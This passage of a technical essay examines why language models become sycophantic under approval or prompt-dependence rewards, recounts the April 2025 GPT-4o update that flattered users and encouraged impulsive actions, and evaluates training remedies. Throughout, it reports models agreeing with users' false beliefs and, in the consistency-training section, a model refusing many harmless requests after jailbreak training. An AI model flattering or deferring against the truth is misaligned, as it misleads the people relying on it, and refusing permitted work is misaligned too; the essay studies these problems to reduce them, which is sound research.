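The models trained on the 20 values agreed inappropriately with 39.9% of the SycoDrift messages, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. In all 20 pairs, the model trained on the value agreed inappropriately more often than the model trained on its opposite. The gap was still growing, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.7 after 500 and nearly 3 after 1,000.

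Three points is a small difference, given what some of the rubrics rewarded. The social harmony rubric instructed the judge to reward avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong", and it produced a difference of only 4 points. The user compliance rubric penalised any disagreement, and it produced a difference of 3.7 points. If 1,000 steps of rewarding agreement almost openly change this model so little, seeing no change after a similar run that rewarded dependence on the prompt wouldn't show that the reward was safe.

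The rubric for responsiveness, which also produced a difference of 3.7 points, rewards agreement as well as dependence on the prompt. The judge scores how directly and fully the response addresses the request, but also has to favour responses that "agree with the user's framing" and penalise unnecessary qualifications. The result therefore can't show what a reward for addressing the request would do by itself.

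A second experiment, on 20 values picked at random, is a better match. Its rubric for context-awareness rewards adapting to the user's situation and penalises a "one-size-fits-all approach", which is close to penalising generic responses. Stressing context-awareness made the model more sycophantic than stressing its opposite. But the rubric also includes fitting content to the user's "evident worldview", so it too rewards mirroring directly. Separating the effect of adapting from that of mirroring would take a rubric that rewards fitting the user's circumstances but not their opinions.

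The random values also show that a judge's approval doesn't always push the model towards agreement, because it depends on the rubric the judge follows. Rubrics that stressed intellectual objectivity, clinical precision or realistic expectations made the model less sycophantic than rubrics that stressed the opposite.

### Warmth without any reward

Models can become more sycophantic even when nobody rewards them for approval. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then used ordinary fine-tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten responses, without a reward model or any comparison between better and worse responses.

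The warm models' error rates on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories were 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The increase was 11 points when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 when they also expressed an emotion. Sycophancy explains part of the increase, but most of it occurred even when users stated no false belief.

The researchers ruled out several other explanations. When three of the models were trained on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, they did about as well as the originals or better, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the errors. The warm responses were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 7 points. The models also hadn't become less capable in general, since all but the smallest kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

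Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two causes. People often soften the truth when they are being kind, so models may learn from human writing that warmth and agreement go together. Alternatively, raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness in earlier training, and the fine-tuning brought that out. Only the second explanation requires rewards for approval, and it makes them the original cause rather than the immediate one. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, because all five models had already been through their developers' usual training. The definition of warmth also included validating language, so the models were learning something close to agreement from the start.

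A dependence reward could also lead to sycophancy indirectly. Some of the preferences Nam and colleagues used for personalisation were for a warm tone. A response in that tone depends on the user's profile, so the reward encourages it, and the warmth might then lead to errors and agreement with the user. This could happen even if the profile contained no opinions, but nobody has tested it.

### The GPT-4o update

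The best-known case of sycophancy in a public chatbot began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o. The new version praised users excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

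This fits the covariance account well. When developers add rewards together, their mean gaps add too, each multiplied by its reward's weight. If the primary reward favoured correction and the thumbs ratings favoured agreement, giving the ratings enough weight would make the combined reward favour agreement. The ratings also come from the people who wrote the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues suspect that this arrangement produces the most bias.

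This account is only OpenAI's early assessment. The company published no results for versions of the model with one change removed, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed. It also didn't say what the primary reward measured. Memory gives a model more information about the user to depend on. OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

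Users' approval was part of the training reward, and it was also part of the evidence that the training had worked. People who tried the model in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because of the users' positive response.

### Are preferred responses more dependent on the prompt?

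The available evidence suggests that people don't consistently prefer responses that depend more on the prompt. Lu and colleagues' measure of how well a response reveals its prompt was no better than chance at predicting which response people preferred. If people did consistently prefer such responses, training on approval would also reward dependence on the prompt, and the two explanations for sycophancy would be hard to tell apart.

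In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the mutual information between question and response in 20,000 pairs from a safety dataset, using two models with seven billion parameters each. The rejected response tended to have the higher mutual information on harmless questions, while the preferred response tended to have it on dangerous ones, though there were many exceptions to both patterns.

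They suggest that on harmless questions people like responses full of information, which are harder for a model to predict than poor responses, which follow common patterns. On dangerous questions, people prefer the safe response, and cautious responses are more uniform than harmful ones.

Zhao and colleagues take the model's average uncertainty about the next word without the question and subtract its average uncertainty with the question. Unlike PMI, this measures how much the question sharpens the model's predictions, not whether it makes the words in the response more likely. A question could make the model confident that the next word is "yes" where the response has "no", and the measured dependence would still be high.

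The difference may explain why refusals look so different in the two studies. A dangerous question can make a model nearly certain that it should refuse, which raises Zhao and colleagues' measure. But it is hard to tell from a refusal which dangerous question prompted it, so Lu and colleagues' decoder treated it as off-topic. Neither study measured agreement, so it remains unknown whether the agreeable responses that people prefer also depend more on the prompt.

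### How the two effects could combine

Rewards for approval and rewards for dependence on the prompt do compete as explanations of today's sycophancy, and approval has more evidence. It explains flattery that fits any prompt, which a dependence reward doesn't encourage, and OpenAI partly blamed user feedback for the GPT-4o update. But approval doesn't explain every case. Ibrahim and colleagues increased sycophancy by imitation, and Blank and colleagues traced the increase in OLMo to pairs that differed mainly in which model had written them.

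The two can still add up in a single model. Suppose a model affirms the kneading theory to 30% of users and denies it to the rest, whatever they believe. As before, raters prefer the reply that agrees with the user 62% of the time, whichever side the user is on. The table shows the effect of each reward with β = 1, treating all affirmations as one reply and all denials as another.

| Training | Affirms to believers | Affirms to people who reject the theory |
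|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 30% |
| PMI only | 30% | 30% |
| Approval only | 41% | 21% |
| Approval, then PMI | 52% | 13% |

Rewarding PMI alone has no effect because the model responds to both groups in the same way. Rewarding approval creates a difference between the groups, which rewarding PMI then widens. The order matters, since training on PMI first and approval second would leave believers at 41%.

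Nam and colleagues applied MIPO to instruction-tuned models. Developers usually train such models on preferences too, so the study probably followed the order in the last row. Running MIPO on copies of the same model from before and after its preference training would test the prediction. If rewards for approval are the main reason models lean towards users, MIPO should increase agreement more in the copy already trained on preferences.

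## Can a model be trained to be specific without being trained to agree?

A dependence reward can strengthen a model's tendency to agree with its users because it treats every part of the prompt alike. The obvious remedy is to reward dependence on only some parts of the prompt.

### Splitting the task from the opinion

Call the task T and the user's stated opinion O. In the baker's message, T is the question about dense bread and O is the theory about kneading. The aim is then

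high I(Y; T | O) and low I(Y; O | T)

In words, the response should depend heavily on the task, whatever the user's opinion, and hardly at all on the opinion once the task is fixed. An ordinary dependence reward mixes the two, because the PMI of a response is the sum of two parts:

[ log p(y|t) − log p(y) ] + [ log p(y|t, o) − log p(y|t) ]

The first bracket measures how well the response fits the task when the opinion is hidden, and the second measures what the opinion adds. In the sourdough example, the first bracket is the same whether the model affirms or denies the kneading theory, so all of the extra agreement comes from the second.

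Suppose developers reward the first bracket and subtract λ times the second. Only the ratio λ/β then affects what the model concludes about kneading:

| λ/β | Affirms to believers | Denies to believers | Affirms to people who reject the theory | Denies to people who reject the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| 2 | 15% | 69% | 62% | 25% |

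With a ratio of 1, the model treats both groups alike. With a ratio of 2, it contradicts both groups, so it affirms a false theory to most of the people who had rejected it. Its replies then depend on the user's opinion again, but in the opposite direction. Low I(Y; O | T) excludes both sycophantic and contrarian models, while a penalty on agreement doesn't exclude contrarian ones.

### Why the opinion can't simply be ignored

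Suppose the baker writes, "My sourdough keeps coming out dense. I'm sure it's the kneading. Short answers only, please." The message contains a false belief about the kneading and a preference for short answers. A good reply respects the preference without agreeing with the belief.

Treating both as O causes problems. Suppose half the bakers blame the kneading, half want short answers, and the two are unrelated. Suppose also that replies differ only in length and in their verdict on the theory.

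| How the model replies | I(Y; O \| T) |
|---|---|
| Same length and same verdict for everyone | 0 |
| Short when asked, same verdict for everyone | 0.69 |
| Same length for everyone, agrees with each user | 0.69 |
| Short when asked, agrees with each user | 1.39 |
| Short when asked, contradicts each user | 1.39 |

The second model is the good one, but it has the same score as a sycophantic model that ignores requests about length. Pushing the score to zero would produce the first model, which is honest but never follows instructions.

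The baker's belief should still influence the wording of the response, but not the verdict. "It isn't the kneading" is useful to this baker because they brought up kneading, and it would be odd to say to someone who hadn't. Evidence, such as the half hour in a stand mixer, is part of the task and may rightly change the verdict. No formula sorts a message into evidence, preference and bare opinion, so each remedy below relies on someone having already sorted it.

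### Penalising copied words

Echoing is the easiest of these faults to target, because a program can detect it by comparing words. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, had a chatbot generate replies and marked every word that belonged to a sequence already in the conversation. For each marked word they added a loss of

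−log(1 − p(word))

to the ordinary training loss. The loss is 2.3 if the model gave the copied word a probability of 0.9, and only 0.1 if it gave it 0.1.

They tested this on conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia passages. In human replies, 16% of the word sequences came from the earlier text, compared with 44% for the ordinary chatbot and 23% after the penalty. The penalty made the model slightly worse at predicting human replies, and its word overlap with them fell slightly, from 0.368 to 0.346. The model also repeated itself more within a reply (3.7% of sequences, up from 1.4%). A second penalty fixed that repetition, but copying from the earlier text then rose to 31%.

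A similar deduction would work with PMI. In the earlier example, a copy of the prompt scored 85 and a good answer scored 30. If the copied question is 20 words long, taking off 3 points per copied word lowers the copy's score to 25, below the good answer's. This penalizes copying directly, unlike the KL penalty or a restricted list of candidates.

Penalising copied words doesn't discourage agreement, since "Yes, that's exactly the cause" copies no words from the baker. Li and colleagues also used their loss to make contradictory replies less likely. That makes sense for a chatbot that says it has two dogs and later says it has none, but if the loss were applied to contradictions of a user's mistaken claims, it would penalise corrections.

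### Making the reward ignore a feature

Developers can also change how the reward model is trained. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, start from the principle that a reward shouldn't change when an irrelevant feature of the text changes. Testing this directly would require two versions of each response that differ only in that feature. Such pairs are hard to get, so the researchers enforce a weaker condition. They group responses by the feature, for example into short and long ones, and penalise the reward model if the distribution of its scores differs between groups. In a "conditional" version, they make this comparison separately for responses that people preferred and responses that people rejected.

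To test sycophancy, they added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to the start of the preferred response in 80% of training pairs and of the rejected response in the other 20%. They then trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama on each reward model and sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase on 93% of prompts. That fell to 63% with the basic penalty and 20% with the conditional one.

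These reductions are large, but they reflect a change in a habit of phrasing rather than in deference. In every prompt, the user had suggested the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" was true, and a model that stopped confirming correct answers would have scored well. The measure is also lenient, because it doesn't count a prompt on which 49 of the 50 responses used the phrase.

The method can reduce accuracy when the feature carries real information. In a separate test of judging whether reviews were positive, the conditional version lowered accuracy on film reviews from about 74% to about 59%, although it raised accuracy on restaurant reviews. Agreement could pose the same problem. If most users are right, agreeing responses are better on average, and forcing agreeing and disagreeing responses to have the same scores would penalise justified agreement.

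### Training for the same answer

A more direct way to lower I(Y; O | T) is to ask the model the question without the opinion and train it to give the same answer when the opinion is there. Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested two ways of doing this in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025). One fine-tunes the model on the answer it gave without the opinion. The other trains the model's activations (the numbers it computes while reading) on the text that both prompts share to match what they were without the opinion.

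The researchers took multiple-choice questions and added a user who prefers a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model avoided sycophancy on new questions of this kind. The last column is for a version of DPO included for comparison.

| Model | Before training | Same response | Same activations | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 72.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 71.9% |
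| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 73.0% |

Training on the response changed accuracy on the unmodified questions by between −1.2 and +1.8 points. Matching activations lowered it by up to 2.5 points. The responses had to come from the model itself. Gemini's accuracy fell from 90% to 66% when the researchers trained it on answers written by the much older GPT-3.5.

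The DPO column matters most for dependence rewards, because its design is MIPO with missing contexts turned upside down. MIPO chooses the response that the model wrote with the user's information and rejects the one it wrote without. Here the chosen response came from the clean question and the rejected one from the question with the opinion. By the same guessing-game argument, the hidden reward is

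log p(y|t) − log p(y|t, o)

which is the second bracket of PMI with its sign reversed. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives everyone the answer it would give without the opinion. With a smaller β, it overshoots into contradicting people, as in the table with λ.

Overshooting can't explain why Gemini did worse, though, since every user in the test was wrong and contradicting them would have helped. Irpan and colleagues don't explain the drop. Gemini may already have resisted most wrong suggestions. Many rejected responses may therefore have been good corrections that mentioned the user's view, while the chosen ones never mentioned it. DPO would then have taught the model to avoid rebuttals. Reading the training pairs would show whether this happened.

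A model that avoided whichever answer the user preferred would also do very well on the same test, and this weakness affects the whole table. Irpan and colleagues warn that models might learn to ignore too much. Their work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, gives a possible example. Training Gemini to respond the same way with or without the disguise cut successful attacks from 68% to 3% on one test, but it also cut the share of harmless requests Gemini answered from 98% to 73% on a set chosen to resemble harmful ones. They chose the final models partly for safety, and expect that mixing in ordinary examples would reduce this drop.

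### Rewarding evidence and resistance separately

Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, come closest to the formal aim. They call a model pressure-independent if its responses have the same distribution with and without pressure from the user, which is the same as zero dependence on the pressure. They call it evidence-responsive if its responses change when the evidence does. A user who explains how a drug moves through the body is supplying evidence, while one who writes "As a doctor, you should agree with me" is applying pressure. (A doctor's opinion is some evidence about medicine, so the line isn't always this clear.)

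For each of 800 questions, they prepared an opinion, a passage that supports it and a passage that opposes it. Simulated users then pressed the opinion with three levels of authority. The model's answer to the same passage without pressure served as the standard, and a second model judged whether two answers agreed or conflicted. The reward had five terms:

- a reward for not contradicting the unpressured answer
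- a reward for supporting it
- a reward for taking the side of the evidence when the evidence opposes the user
- a penalty for hedging or endorsing the user's opinion
- a reward for correctness in maths and physics

When users suggested a wrong answer in a form the training hadn't covered, the sycophancy rate fell by 16 to 17 percentage points in all five models tested, for example from 71.5% to 55.0% for Llama 3.1. Responsiveness to evidence also increased. On factual questions, the score for how strongly Mistral's answers conflicted when it was given opposing passages rose from 0.29 to 0.38. Removing one reward term at a time mostly damaged the behaviour that term was meant to teach, which supports keeping the terms separate.

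The first stage of training, ordinary fine-tuning on answers given without pressure, made Llama 3.1 more likely to give in to pressure. Under the strongest pressure, it kept its position on 74% of opinion questions, down from 89%. Training with the reward then raised that to 95%. When the KL penalty was too weak, the model collapsed into short, evasive replies. On the ELEPHANT test, the trained models offered less emotional validation and gave more direct advice, but they accepted users' framings and took both sides of moral disputes as much as before.

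Another flaw in the penalty for endorsing the user's opinion is that it applies even when the passage supports the user. The other terms seem to have outweighed it. After training, Llama 3.1 kept its position at least 97% of the time when the evidence supported the user. But those prompts included a passage that proved the user right, and most prompts from people who are right don't include one.

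### Paying for surprisingly common answers

The methods so far need someone to identify the opinion, the evidence or the unwanted phrase in the training data. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) uses a reward that compares a model's answers to one another. The reward comes from the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that Dražen Prelec designed in 2004 to get honest answers from survey respondents when nobody can check the answers.

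The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, with the user's opinion included each time, and also predicts what percentage of people would answer "true". Each answer then earns

log (share of the group that gave this answer / share that the group predicted)

where the predicted share is a geometric mean. Suppose 40 of the 64 responses say kneading isn't the cause, and the group predicted an even split. Each of those responses earns ln(0.625/0.5), or 0.22, and each response that blames the kneading earns ln(0.375/0.5), or −0.29. A second part of the score penalises inaccurate predictions.

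This should favour honesty because a response that concludes "false" will tend to predict more "false" answers than one that concludes "true". The group's prediction mixes the two, so for whichever answer a response reaches, the group's prediction will tend to be lower than its own. Reporting its actual conclusion is therefore likely to score well. Mytsyk and colleagues prove that repeating the user's view regardless of that conclusion scores lower on average in a large enough group, provided that the responses behave like rational survey respondents with accurate predictions.

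That condition matters because if 40 of the 64 responses had followed the user while the group predicted an even split, following the user would have earned the 0.22. The researchers expected sycophancy to rise early in training, before the predictions became accurate, and saw this in four of five runs.

This reward is also related to mutual information, but not the kind PMI measures. On average, honest answers earn the mutual information between one response's conclusion and the model's overall belief, given another response's conclusion. All 64 responses share the same prompt, so matching it earns nothing in itself. If every response agrees with the user and predicts that the others will too, each scores zero. Under PMI, a model that always agreed with its users would keep earning a positive reward for it, as long as its users disagreed with one another. However, when every response scores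 zero, the reward can't change the model, so a completely sycophantic model would stay sycophantic.

The researchers trained SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model, on 800 questions. On 100 new questions, the share of answers that changed when the user's opinion was added fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 points. Fine-tuning on examples with known answers reduced the share of changed answers slightly further, to 1%, with about an eightieth of the computation, so the serum is mainly of interest when the answers aren't known.

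The training transferred poorly to other models. With the ordinary prompt, three of the other four became slightly more sycophantic on the same questions. The fourth, Phi-3, improved by 9 points, but later in training it began giving the same answer with and without the opinion, and the researchers had to pick an earlier version by checking its accuracy. All five models did keep their answers for longer when a user kept pushing, three of them significantly. The theory is also incomplete, because rewarding only accurate predictions reduced sycophancy by 14 points even though that part of the score doesn't depend on the answer. And since the reward favours the answer the model already leans towards, it would also preserve a wrong one.

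### When the user is right

A model could pass most of these tests by never changing its answer when challenged. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) points out that most studies of challenged answers count only the correct answers a model abandons, not the wrong ones it fixes. The serum experiment counts a change in either direction as sycophancy, so it would penalize a model that habitually disagrees with users, but also one that accepts a good correction.

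Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested for over-correction directly in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*. They collected 1,000 questions that a model had answered wrongly, and had the user hesitantly suggest the right answer. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B's results on this test with its accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer. Without any remedy, that accuracy was 11.5%.

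| Remedy | Correct when the user is wrong | Accepts the answer when the user is right |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the model to think step by step | 7.5% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning to disagree with false claims | 21.6% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | 37.0% | 50.2% |
| SMART, the researchers' method | 50.3% | 79.6% |

After fine-tuning to disagree, the three models tested accepted only 27 to 47% of valid corrections. After training with SMART, they accepted 65 to 80%. SMART searches through many lines of reasoning and rewards each step for how much it reduces the model's uncertainty about the correct answer. In effect, it rewards dependence on the truth instead of on the prompt, so it needs an answer key. The paper gives no acceptance rate for the models before training, so it is hard to say how much over-correction each remedy caused. When Mytsyk and colleagues rebuilt SMART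 for SmolLM3, the effect was much smaller, with sycophancy falling only from 23% to 17%, though their version differs from the published one.

Reducing sycophancy may by default over-correct a model. Shapira and colleagues, in their work on in-context updating, looked for the weights that support sycophancy in two open models and set 1,000 of them, out of billions, to zero. The models gave in to users less often, even with new questions and new kinds of pressure, and kept nearly all of their general ability. But they also became less likely to accept corrections from experts, reference works and tools, including correct ones. When the researchers repeated the search using only examples of updating on reliable sources, about a third of the weights they found were the same as in the first search.

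This shows that deference and useful updating depend on some of the same weights, but training may still be able to separate them. When the researchers chose which weights to remove, they included no examples of useful updating among the behaviours to protect. Mohsin and colleagues rewarded useful updating and got more of it, along with less deference. Shapira and colleagues consider separating the two an open goal and expect it to take targeted training.

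Making a model's answers fully independent of user pressure might not be desirable. "Are you sure?" contains no evidence, but *Room to Reconsider* reports that it can help a model fix its own mistakes if the model has room to reason before it answers. Steering against sycophancy also suppresses this self-correction, by an amount that depends on the reply's length limit.

### Adding a remedy to a dependence reward

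Some of these remedies would be awkward to combine with a method like MIPO. The truth serum needs answers that a program can count, which advice about bread doesn't provide. SMART needs an answer key, and the invariance penalty needs a separate reward model. The correction that Shapira and colleagues derived for approval rewards would fit, but it needs a detector for agreement with false claims. A deduction for copied words needs no labels and could be added without changes.

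For opinions, the chosen response has to be one that the user's opinion didn't influence. Without that condition, making the rejected responses differ from the chosen ones only in the user's opinion would teach the model to match the opinion, as MIPO's random user contexts can.

MIPO could achieve this with one change. The model would generate the chosen response from a copy of the prompt that omits the opinion but keeps the request for a short answer. The rejected response would come from an unrelated prompt with any opinion also removed, and DPO would train on the full prompt. By the guessing-game argument, the hidden reward is then log p(y|t) − log p(y), the first bracket alone, where the task t includes the request for brevity. In the sourdough example with β = 1, the model would affirm the theory to 50% of believers, as it did before training, instead of 69%. The reward would still favour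 specific answers but would no longer amplify agreement.

This wouldn't remove the lean that the model started with. Consistency training could, and it suits MIPO because it also uses only the model's own responses. Doing it after MIPO would be safer. Suppose it came first and left the model affirming the theory to 32% of believers and 28% of everyone else. Ordinary MIPO with β = 1 would double that 4-point gap, and at MIPO's actual setting of β = 0.1, the ideal policy would widen it to about 42 points.

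Nobody seems to have tried either combination. The DPO comparison by Irpan and colleagues comes closest, and it helped the smallest model greatly but made the strongest one worse. It didn't include a reward for being specific, user preferences to preserve, or users who were right. A proper trial would need all three. In the baker example, that means checking that the reply is short when the user asks for a short one, that the verdict on hand-kneading is the same for believers and doubters, and that the verdict changes when someone mentions half an hour in the mixer.
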